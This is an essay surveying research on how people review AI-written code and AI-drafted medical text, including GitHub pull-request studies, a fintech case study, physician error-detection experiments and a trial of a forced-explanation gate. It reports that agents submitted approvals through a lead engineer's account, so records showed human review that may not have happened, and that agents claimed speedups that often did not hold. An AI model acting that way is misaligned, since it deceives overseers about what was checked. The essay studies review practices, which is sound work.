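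## How people review code written by AI agents in real projects

When a coding agent opens a pull request, GitHub records who commented on it, who approved it and when someone merged it. Researchers can use these records to study reviews of real changes in thousands of projects. But the records don't show which errors reviewers missed, because nobody plants faults in a working project to see who finds them.

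### Who looks at an agent's pull request

Agarwal and colleagues built their theory of code review from blog posts and Reddit threads, and also analysed the records of 2,860 public GitHub projects. Each project had at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, and had pull requests from both agents and people. The records cover more than 2.5 million pull requests from January 2020 to February 2026, but agents opened hardly any of them before 2025.

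About half of the agents' pull requests (50.2%) drew no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. But projects merged similar shares without any human review, 34.5% for agents and 30.5% for people. The two comparisons can differ partly because a reviewer can approve a change without commenting on it. The human review figures also average each project's own share, so a few huge projects don't dominate them.

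| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who gave an agent its task counts as the author, someone other than the author took part in reviewing 25.4% of agents' pull requests, compared with 48.0% of people's. But that person didn't write the code, so she could also count as an independent reviewer. By that count, someone who hadn't written the code looked at 65.5% of agents' pull requests, more than the 48.0% for people's.

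Agarwal and colleagues consider both definitions defensible. Which is better depends on the error. If a programmer tells an agent that children aged 12 and under pay half fare and it writes `age < 12`, she is well placed to notice the error. If she wrongly tells it "under 12", the code will match her mistake, and a second person is more likely than she is to catch it.

Among all merged pull requests from agents, the share that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the steady 14% for people's pull requests. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours for agents' pull requests, and from about five hours to eight for people's. Some projects seem to have chosen what to review based on risk. Projects that merged agents' work unreviewed did so for 69% of changes to tests but only 25% of bug fixes.

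### Comparisons within the same projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) uses AIDev, a large dataset of agents' pull requests collected from GitHub in 2025. Of 33,596 agent pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, 61.4% had no recorded review. The share was only 28.9% among the 9,616 from projects for which the researchers also had human pull requests and, by subtraction, about 74% among the rest.

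In the shared projects, 34.5% of people's pull requests had no recorded review. Anyone who compared this with the overall 61.4% for agents would conclude that reviewers neglect agents' code, when projects that received both kinds reviewed agents' code slightly more often. Converting the published counts to shares of all pull requests in the shared projects gives:

| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
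|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI agents only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By AI agents and people | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| By people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

Among pull requests that had any review, AI agents were the only reviewers for 57.63% of those written by agents and 52.93% of those written by people. The high figure for agents mostly reflects how heavily these projects used AI reviewers, whoever had written the code. People took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's.

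The comments in those reviews differed more. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues classed most of the rest as human review, but this category includes remarks as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so it isn't evidence that anyone read the code closely.

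### Longer conversations about fewer changes

Other records suggest that people put more effort into reviewing agents' code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations, each attached to a block of changed code, from 300 projects between 2022 and November 2025. Conversations started by people averaged 1.76 comments when the code was human-written and about 1.97, or 11.8% more, when an agent had written it.

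Only 6,519 of the 278,790 conversations were of that second kind, and a conversation exists only if somebody had something to say. Pull requests that nobody commented on don't appear in this comparison at all. A rough calculation, combining these averages with Agarwal and colleagues' figures for silent pull requests, shows how both findings can hold. Suppose that every pull request with comments has exactly one conversation. Then 100 pull requests of each kind would receive:

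people's: 62.1 × 1.76 ≈ 109 comments

agents': 49.8 × 1.97 ≈ 98 comments

Agents' pull requests get fewer comments in total, though each conversation about them is longer. The two studies used different projects, so these totals are only illustrative.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that practitioners were more willing to review AI-written pull requests that were limited in scope, came with evidence of testing and had a responsive person behind them. If reviewers act on these preferences, the pull requests they discuss will differ from the ones they merge quickly or leave alone. Zhong and colleagues also chose projects that had been active every month since 2022 and had at least 100 pull requests with AI reviews. These projects probably have firmer review habits than many of the smaller ones in Agarwal and colleagues' sample.

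Some of the extra comments came from agents. In about two-thirds of the conversations that people started about agents' code, an agent joined in after the person's first turn. In one, the agent offered to do things it couldn't do, and the reviewer complained about the offer. That made the conversation longer without anyone checking more code. Reviewers also asked fewer questions about the purpose or design of agents' code. Such questions opened 17% of the conversations about agents' code, compared with 31% of those about people's code.

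### Which AI review suggestions projects adopt

Zhong and colleagues also studied AI agents reviewing code, nearly all of it written by people. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later change made the line more like the suggested version and the project merged the pull request. Projects adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of the 25,673 from human reviewers.

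Developers adopted about 14,600 suggestions from AI reviewers and 14,500 from human reviewers, but the AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions. Most of the AI suggestions probably got little attention, since about 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started about human-written code ended without a reply.

The researchers examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a response. Of these, 28.7% were wrong. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem differently, so the comment was useful even though the proposed code wasn't. The adoption rate therefore understates how much AI reviewers help, though these percentages may not apply to suggestions that nobody answered.

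Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewer's suggestions, so they don't accept whatever it proposes. This rate is closer to the 7% to 8% for AI comments at Mozilla and Ubisoft than to the 89% that participants kept in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. But rejecting most suggestions isn't evidence of careful reading, because a developer can ignore a suggestion without looking at it. The study also didn't count how many adopted suggestions were wrong.

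Adopted AI suggestions added roughly one extra branch, such as an `if`, for every ten suggestions, while human suggestions added almost none. This small increase in complexity could build up over thousands of changes, and in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, people accepted more wrong fixes when the code was complex.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

A reviewer who has seen many good pull requests from an agent may start to check them less carefully. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the AIDev dataset. They examined 11,429 reviews, made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. They divided each person's reviews chronologically into ten equal stages. From the first stage to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, while comments on particular lines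 fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. In the same projects, the approval rate for human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either, so easier reviews don't obviously explain the change.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation for the results is habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after repeated good experiences. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). The researchers argue that if reviewers had simply come to trust the agents for good reason, they would have approved more but inspected as thoroughly as before.

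Reviewers can leave fewer comments while still reading just as much of the code. If an agent's code improves, a reviewer who reads every line will find fewer problems, so she will approve more and comment less. This would produce much the same correlation. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality over time, and they acknowledge that the agents may have improved during the period.

Yu and colleagues' results don't conflict with the fall in unreviewed pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues found, because a project can start reviewing more of its agents' work while its regular reviewers say less about each change. The two periods also barely overlap, since Agarwal and colleagues' main comparison begins in May 2025 and Yu and colleagues' data end that summer.

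### Identical approvals at a fintech startup

Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they could not identify cases where someone had read the code carefully and approved it without commenting. They could also have mistaken an agent's review for a person's, because a comment or approval under a person's name may come from an agent using that person's account.

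*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how code written by AI agents was reviewed at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Manji was the technical lead of a three-person engineering team and ran many sessions of the coding agent Claude Code at once, mostly through his own GitHub account. The company was preparing for an audit and wanted GitHub's records to show that a second person had approved every change.

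From 3 October 2026, GitHub blocked any change to the main version of the code unless it had passed its tests and been approved from an account other than the author's. By 16 October, the team had merged 263 pull requests, not counting automatic updates to outside libraries, and all of them met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those, the change also showed signs of an agent's work. GitHub recorded these 57 as one person approving another's code, although an agent had submitted the approval and an agent had written at least some of the code.

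Manji made the decision on some of these 71 changes himself and the agent passed it on, so he doesn't conclude that nobody checked them. He left the other decisions to the agent. He kept no record of which were which, and GitHub recorded them all as ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

The other 192 merges had an approval from one of the two engineers' accounts, but agents were involved in these too. One engineer had AI agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. The engineer told Manji, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line" (a diff shows the changed lines). GitHub recorded these approvals the same way as those Manji had left entirely to an agent.

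A detailed review may be weak evidence of how much the reviewer read. On 14 October, an engineer approved eight linked pull requests in ten minutes, each with a review of 459 to 870 characters. The pull requests changed 1,325 lines in total. Agents may have drafted those reviews, and the engineer may have studied the changes beforehand. A researcher who measured comment length would class all eight as thorough without knowing whether either was true.

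On 16 October, the engineer who worked with review agents approved two more agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub doesn't interpret the text of an approval, so it counted both approvals as complete. The team merged both changes through Manji's account before anyone had made the fix. The engineer later submitted the fix for one of them separately.

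These errors got through even though the reviewer had found them, so closer reading would not have helped. Requesting changes instead of approving would have helped, because GitHub can block a merge until the reviewer is satisfied. Manji recommends doing this whenever approval is conditional.

The case covers one small company, and Manji directed the agents, managed the two engineers and wrote the paper, so it can't show how common these practices are. But it suggests a problem for large studies of project records. Of the 786 pull requests the company merged between July and October, 428 came from Manji's account with no sign that an agent was involved. He could check 342 of these against saved logs, and found that an agent had opened 330 of them. Agarwal and colleagues identify agents by account names, branch names and marks left in the first change, so their method would probably count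 many such pull requests as human. If other developers work this way, the human comparison groups in these studies include a lot of work done by agents.

### What reviewers say they check

Questionnaires can cover the parts of a review that aren't recorded. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners what most often convinces a reviewer that she has checked a change enough to approve it. For human-written pull requests, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behaviour (41.0%), followed by being able to reason through all the critical cases (28.5%). For AI-written ones, 55.2% chose reasoning through the cases and 23.8% chose tests. In the railway's fare function, one critical case is a passenger aged exactly 12.

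Respondents also described checking complicated logic in a more hands-on way when AI wrote it. With AI-written code, 65.0% said they run or inspect tests, compared with 52.1% for human-written code, and 20.5% said they rewrite part of the logic themselves, compared with 11.1%. Of the 158 who explained why AI-written pull requests are harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't. Another common complaint was that the code may have no author who can explain what it is meant to do.

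These answers suggest close reading, while the project records show many pull requests with no comments. The difference may come partly from who answered. Rahman and colleagues recruited some respondents from projects that receive agents' pull requests, but they only approached people who had posted at least one review comment, which excluded anyone who merges agents' work without ever commenting. People may also describe how they think they should review rather than how they do. In one of the articles that Agarwal and colleagues collected, the writer says that an engineer with 200 AI-generated pull requests to review in a single work cycle is "skimming, not reading".

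The two engineers at Bashi AI both said that reviewing was useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. An agent's new test had passed the project's automatic checks, but when one of the engineers ran it five times, it failed three times, a problem that reading the test might not have revealed.

### Problems found after merging

No study so far appears to have measured both how closely reviewers read agents' code and whether defects turned up later. Several studies have looked at what happens after a merge, but they didn't measure how closely reviewers read the code, so they can't show whether skimming led to any later defects.

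In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) took merged pull requests from the AIDev dataset, in projects with at least 500 stars, and looked for later pull requests that fixed a problem the original had introduced. Two people labelled a sample of possible fixes, and a language model, which largely agreed with human labels, classified the rest. In the first half of 2025, 3.68% of agents' pull requests needed such a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% range 1.10 to 2.39).

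That difference could come from the code or from its review. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the faults in people's code, so that d = 0.6 in the formula for escaped errors, N × p × (1 − d). If they also catch 60% in agents' code, agents' pull requests would need about 57% more faults each to produce the higher rate. If both kinds of pull request start with the same number of faults, reviewers would have to catch only about 37% of those in agents' code. The records fit either explanation. Faults in agents' code may also be easier to get fixed, since the same agent wrote about 70% of the fixes to agents' pull requests.

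When they were merged, the pull requests that later needed a fix looked almost the same as those that didn't. The exception, within a project, was the number of commits (saved sets of changes). Pull requests with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a later fix. That might reflect a harder task as much as a worse review.

Agents do better on other measures. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and counted how often projects completely reversed them. Projects reversed pull requests from OpenAI Codex about half as often as those from people, and pull requests from Devin, another agent, about 1.3 times as often as those from people. Reversal rates for the other three agents did not differ detectably from the rate for people.

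*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) directly tested whether lenient review had let more defects through at one company. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-labelled pull request than after merging one without the label. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they were probably busier in general. After adjusting for this, the study found a difference of 0.3 points, which chance could easily explain. The study could not determine whether a fix changed the same code as the earlier pull request, so it might have missed a real effect.

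For *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), Qi, Li and colleagues identified 1,262 agent pull requests meant to make software faster, and tested merged code themselves instead of waiting for someone to report a problem. In one pull request, the agent claimed to have cut a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer tightened the time limit in the accompanying test, and another approved the change. They merged the pull request 1.1 hours after the agent opened it, and nobody reported measuring the speed again.

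The researchers ran 30 merged fixes and found that 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down. In 14 of the 30, the program also behaved differently on inputs that its tests didn't cover. Some of the maintainers who accepted these fixes may have read the code carefully and still missed the problems, because the surest way to check a claim about speed is to run the program.

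## Errors left in suggested text

A doctor who doubts a sentence in a drafted reply to a patient has to check it against the patient's message, the medical record and her own knowledge, whereas a programmer can run the code she doubts. Many hospitals now offer their doctors such drafts because patients send far more online messages than they did before the COVID-19 pandemic. A language model drafts a reply inside the hospital's record system, and the doctor can edit it, send it unchanged or write her own.

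### Four flawed drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check these drafts. They asked 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, edit them where necessary and "send" them in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. Going by the descriptions in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, two were false statements and two were omissions:

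| Error in the draft | Kind of error | What a physician needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled name of a medicine | False statement | The correct name |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | False statement | The current guidance |
| No mention that the symptoms might mean a blood clot | Omission | To think of a clot herself |
| No mention that a child might have diabetic ketoacidosis | Omission | To think of ketoacidosis herself |

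The child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. But the draft contained only generic advice about stomach viruses, which might have suited another child.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts containing four errors. The average physician missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

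The miss rates are imprecise because there were so few participants. For the ketoacidosis, the 95% range is about 53% to 89%. Even at the lower figure, about half of physicians would miss a child's emergency that the draft also missed.

### Editing a draft without correcting it

Between 7 and 9 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, 4 to 8 must have edited the draft but left the error in.

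The experiment is good evidence that errors escaped, but it can't show how many escaped because physicians skimmed. Edits are the only sign in these results that a physician read the draft, and they are a weak sign. A physician may have reworded the greeting and skimmed the rest, or read the whole draft, agreed with it and sent it unchanged.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention may have slipped because most of the drafts were sound. Serious errors may be rarer in real drafts than in the experiment, where 22% of drafts had them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation with hypothetical cancer patients in which about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If the low-prevalence effect applies to prose, physicians would miss a larger share of such errors at work than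 they did in the experiment.

### What physicians write without a draft

Every message in the experiment came with a draft, so the results don't show how the same physicians would have replied without one. Fifteen of the 20 physicians overlooked the ketoacidosis. If 5 would have overlooked it anyway, the draft accounts for 10 of the misses. If 15 would have, the draft made no difference. The 14 sound drafts may also have prevented mistakes that physicians would have made on their own. Physicians caught these four errors about a third of the time, but we can't tell from the experiment whether drafts add errors overall.

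Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, compared writing with and without AI drafts. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After a one-hour break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians then rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was written.

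| | Written by hand | Unedited AI draft | AI draft edited by a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Median writing time | 69.5 seconds | – | 32.0 seconds |

The edited drafts scored higher than the handwritten notes and took less than half the time. Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly lowered their scores for correctness and completeness. However, the physicians always wrote by hand first, so they already knew the cases when they edited the drafts. The raters also agreed poorly about correctness. When Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first 50 cases, the gap in correctness between edited and handwritten notes shrank to 0.06 points, which chance could easily explain.

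Song and colleagues also checked the 50 drafts for errors and found one fabrication and six omissions. The fabrication was a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

It helps to compare these omissions with what people leave out when they write unaided. Six physicians had each written up the six cases by hand, and 21 of those 36 notes lacked the same item as the draft. Even if nobody restored a missing item while editing, the drafts could have caused at most 15 of the 36 omissions. The comparison is also biased against the drafts, because it counted only items they left out and not items that physicians forgot and the drafts included.

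### Good proofreaders with a spelling checker

Long before language models, Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and colleagues tested whether a writing tool can make people miss errors they would otherwise catch. In their 2005 experiment, 65 students edited a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five examples of each of three things:

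- errors that the checker underlined
- errors that it didn't underline, such as "role-out" for "roll-out"
- correct phrases that it underlined by mistake

The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker groups by their scores on standardised verbal tests. With the checker on, both groups left fewer of the underlined errors in the letter, and the weaker students caught up with the stronger ones. But both groups also made more of the correct phrases wrong by following bad advice. Stronger students using the checker left about twice as many of the errors it didn't underline as stronger students working without it, and did no better on those errors than the weaker students.

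The San Mateo Daily Journal reported average error counts for 33 undergraduates. Without the checker, the stronger students made 5 errors and the weaker ones 12.3. With it, they made 16 and 17, so the stronger students lost nearly all of their advantage here too. The letter in the full experiment contained only 15 test items, so these averages must come from a different way of counting.

Because some students worked without the tool, this experiment provides evidence that a tool can cause people to miss errors, which Biro and colleagues' design could not. But a spelling checker marks existing text rather than writing new text, and users seem to treat the lack of a mark as a sign that a phrase is fine. Their position is closer to that of a code reviewer who starts from a machine's list of problems than to that of a doctor with a drafted reply.

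The checker's overall effect depends on what share of the errors it underlines, so the experiment also doesn't show that people should turn it off. Suppose a good proofreader misses 30% of errors without the checker. With it, she misses 10% of the errors it underlines and 60% of the others. In a letter with ten errors, she would miss an average of three without the checker. With it, she would miss 1.5 if it underlines nine of the errors and 4.5 if it underlines only three.

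### When people do correct the text

People can correct machine-written text much better than Biro and colleagues' physicians did. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 medical notes that physicians had dictated. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording and counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care.

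| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the physician | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-written medical notes, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but of the 447 significant errors removed, transcriptionists caught 427 before the physicians saw the notes. The physicians removed 20 of the remaining 41, or about half, even though they had dictated the notes and were in a good position to know what each should say. The errors that reached them were probably harder to catch.

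In one case, a physician dictated a prescription for the painkiller oxycodone every four hours "as needed". The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it when they checked the text.

Clinicians are also selective about AI drafts at work. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-week pilot at Stanford in which 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts available when they replied. Hu and colleagues list two other pilots, in which clinicians used 12% and 17.5% of drafts. In the second, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If both percentages are shares of all drafts, that is about 15% of the drafts they used, well below the 35% to 45% in Biro and colleagues' simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through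 patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that clinicians in pilots nearly always needed to edit a draft before sending it.

Clinicians in these pilots could ignore a weak draft, and their replies went to real patients, which probably explains much of the difference. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025) reports higher use in a hospital where staff worked in a language other than English. Clinicians there started from the draft for 58% of replies, and those who kept more than a tenth of a draft tended to keep most of it.

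The pilots measured how often clinicians used drafts, how long they took and what they thought of them, but not how many errors remained in the replies. Physicians can edit a draft heavily and still miss errors, as those who edited Biro and colleagues' flawed drafts did, and light editing may be enough if a draft has few errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) describes a pilot of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of 960 notes untouched, but those figures alone don't show whether they corrected every error.

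When clinicians edit AI-drafted notes, they mostly correct facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits. Of these, 40.0% involved tests and procedures, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medicines, while only 7.2% concerned language and style. One clinician, for example, changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 milligrams. Clinicians who make such corrections are reading for content. But the researchers sampled only edited notes and did not look at the errors clinicians missed.

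### The cost of careful editing

Checking a draft properly takes up time that the draft was meant to save. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) at Dartmouth estimated how much editing drafted replies to patients would need. They collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians, used 144,000 to train models, and took their test cases from the rest. No clinician edited the drafts for the study; a language model compared each one with a clinician's reply to the same message and worked out what the clinician would have had to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply.

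Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, after the researchers told it what clinicians' replies usually cover. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. To turn such a draft into her own reply, a clinician would have to delete about four-fifths of it and write more than half of the reply herself. Seegmiller and colleagues combined the two percentages into one score, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

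The estimated 26% reduction in editing is slightly more than the 24% that another clinician's reply would have achieved as a draft. Clinicians answer the same message differently, so a draft can be acceptable without resembling what a particular clinician would have written. The 26% applies to a clinician who edits the draft until it matches the reply she would have written herself. A clinician who corrected only what was wrong or missing would have less to do. The estimate also counts deleting a sentence as the same amount of work as adding one, and leaves out the time needed to read the draft.

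Timothy Burdick, a family physician who worked on the study, guesses that clinicians would benefit substantially only if they had to edit less than 30% of a draft. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, he says that someone who has to change 75% of a draft may spend more time and energy than she would writing the reply from scratch. Seegmiller and colleagues have not yet measured how long editing takes.

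Pilots that did measure time found little or no saving. Stanford's clinicians averaged 260 seconds per reply before the pilot and 268 during it, a difference that chance could explain. In the hospital where clinicians used 58% of drafts, they wrote faster when they kept much of a draft, but spent longer reading before they started writing. Physicians in another pilot, included in Hu and colleagues' review, also spent longer reading and no less time replying.

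The extra reading suggests that clinicians did look at the drafts. It also gives busy doctors a reason to stop, because skipping it is the easiest way to save the time they expected to save. At Stanford, clinicians reported a much lower mental workload during the pilot, even though they worked no faster. Editing may have been easier than writing from scratch, but people would also report less effort if they checked less carefully.

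Better drafts would reduce the conflict between saving time and checking properly. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to judge drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 1 to 4, with lower scores meaning less editing, drafts from Epic's record system averaged 2.38, while drafts from systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.46 and 1.41. The studyAscores reflect the clinicians' impressions rather than measured editing times, and the clinicians could have overlooked errors in drafts that seemed to need no changes.

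### Prose has no compiler

If a programmer misspells a function's name, the compiler or the running program will usually report an error, but the wrong medicine name in a note triggers no such error. In one of Zhou and colleagues' notes, the software changed Rapamune, which helps prevent the rejection of a transplanted organ, to verapamil, a heart drug, and left the dose at 4 milligrams. A spelling checker wouldn't flag the change, because both are real medicines.

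Tests can also protect a programmer who hasn't read the code closely. Anyone who knows the railway's rule can write a test that checks that a twelve-year-old is charged half fare, and the test will fail whenever someone changes `<=` to `<`. A hospital could automatically compare the medicines in a draft with the patient's prescriptions, but a test for whether a reply takes a child's symptoms seriously enough would be much harder to write, so the person reading the draft has to judge that.

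Omissions are especially difficult to catch. O'Kane and colleagues point out that the reader has to recognise what is absent, with no wrong words to correct. Code can also omit something, such as a rule for a passenger whose age is missing, but the program may crash when it processes that passenger's record, and somebody will then look for the cause. A reply without a warning about ketoacidosis looks complete, and the first sign of trouble may be that the child gets worse.

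Omissions are common in AI-written notes. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025) compared five note-writing systems using simulated consultations. Their average omission rates ranged from about 13% to 34%, and their rates of false additions from about 1% to 7%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a larger evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, which covered 12,999 sentences. The models left out content from 3.45% of transcript sentences and made something up in 1.47% of note sentences.

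The gap between omissions and fabrications narrows for serious errors. O'Kane and colleagues report that 16.7% of the omissions and 44% of the fabrications could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment. That is about 6 serious omissions per 1,000 transcript sentences and 6 serious fabrications per 1,000 note sentences. A reviewer who looked only for false statements would miss many of the serious errors.

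There is less evidence that people are worse at noticing omissions than false statements. In Biro and colleagues' study, physicians missed both kinds of error at similar rates, but there were only two examples of each, so the particular cases may matter more than the kind. Zhou and colleagues' figures don't show a clear difference either. Between the transcriptionist's version and the signed note, the number of missing-word errors fell by 24% and the number of added-word errors fell by 18%.

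Dictated notes may be a poor guide to AI-drafted replies to patients, however, because anyone can find a missing word in a note by comparing it with the recording. There is no recording of what a reply should have said. Dartmouth describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and wrote in about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply saying that the medication might require some changes to her diet, but her physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant.

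Drafts most often lack questions like that. Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that 36% of clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, compared with 2% of drafts from models without special guidance or training. For questions about medicines, the figures were 30% and 5%. The drafts were far more likely than the clinicians' replies to offer an assessment or a treatment plan, so a draft looks complete to a doctor who skims it. She might be more likely to think of the missing question if she had to write down possible causes before opening the draft. A later section covers tests of forcing steps in AI-assisted writing.

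## A trial of making programmers explain code before inserting it

Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested the Explanation Gate, an artificial replacement for Spinellis's control gate (the need to understand code before changing it). The Explanation Gate keeps generated code out of a program until the programmer has explained how the code works. This makes it a forced reading step, a requirement that people can meet only by reading a suggestion.

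The 78 participants were either students of computing and related subjects or recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a toolkit for building web pages. They had up to 90 minutes to build an application in which students log in, search for courses and enrol. Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 people to each of three groups. The first group wrote the code by hand, with React's documentation but no AI. The second used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely in the code editor Cursor. The third used the same model and editor with the gate switched on.

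### How the gate works

In Cursor, a programmer asks for code in a side panel and clicks "Apply" to merge the answer into her file. With the gate on, the process has four steps:

1. A plugin intercepts the click and blocks the change. If she edits the file directly to get around the block, the plugin undoes the edit.
2. A window asks her to explain the causal logic of the code and how it handles "state updates", meaning changes to the data the page keeps track of, such as the list of courses a student has joined.
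3. A second model, GPT-4o, grades her explanation from 1 to 5.
4. A grade of 3 or more releases the change. Otherwise the window stays locked and displays a comment on what is missing, and she has to try again.

Participants met the gate an average of 6.6 times, roughly once for each major part of the application, so they were usually explaining large insertions. Sankaranarayanan illustrates the grades with sample explanations of the code that enrols a student in a course, which the table paraphrases:

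| Grade | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clicking the button adds the course to the list. | Blocked |
| 2 | A function sends the course to the database and then changes the page. | Blocked |
| 3 | The code waits for the database to confirm before it changes the list, so the two can't disagree. | Released |
| 5 | The code changes the page immediately but reverses the change if the request fails. | Released |

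Anyone who had used the page could give the first answer without opening the code. To score a 3, a programmer has to explain why the code does things in a particular order.

### Courses that vanished

Once the building phase was over, all three groups lost access to AI. Sankaranarayanan then put a fault into the enrolment code of each participant's program. Here is a simplified version of such code before the change:

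```
const reply = await save(course);
if (reply.ok) { show(course); }
else { undo(course); }
```

The word `await` makes the program wait for the database to reply. If the database has saved the course, the page displays it, and if not, the program reverses the enrolment. The fault removed both the waiting and the reversal:

```
const reply = save(course);
show(course);
```

The page now displays the course whether or not the database has saved it. On a slow connection, a student could see that she had enrolled, refresh the page and find the course gone. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

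| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the fault | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| Average building time | 88.4 minutes | 48.2 minutes | 64.6 minutes |
| Average score on tests of the finished application | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |

The gap between the two AI groups is 38 percentage points. With so few people, the 95% range runs from about 14 to 63 points, so the gate group's advantage is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The comparison with writing by hand is less certain, as the gate group could have been anywhere from 33 points worse to 18 points better. Many people who wrote by hand also ran out of time, and Sankaranarayanan confirmed that participants in the two AI groups had working enrolment code but did not confirm this for the hand-writing group, so some of that group may have faced a different repair.

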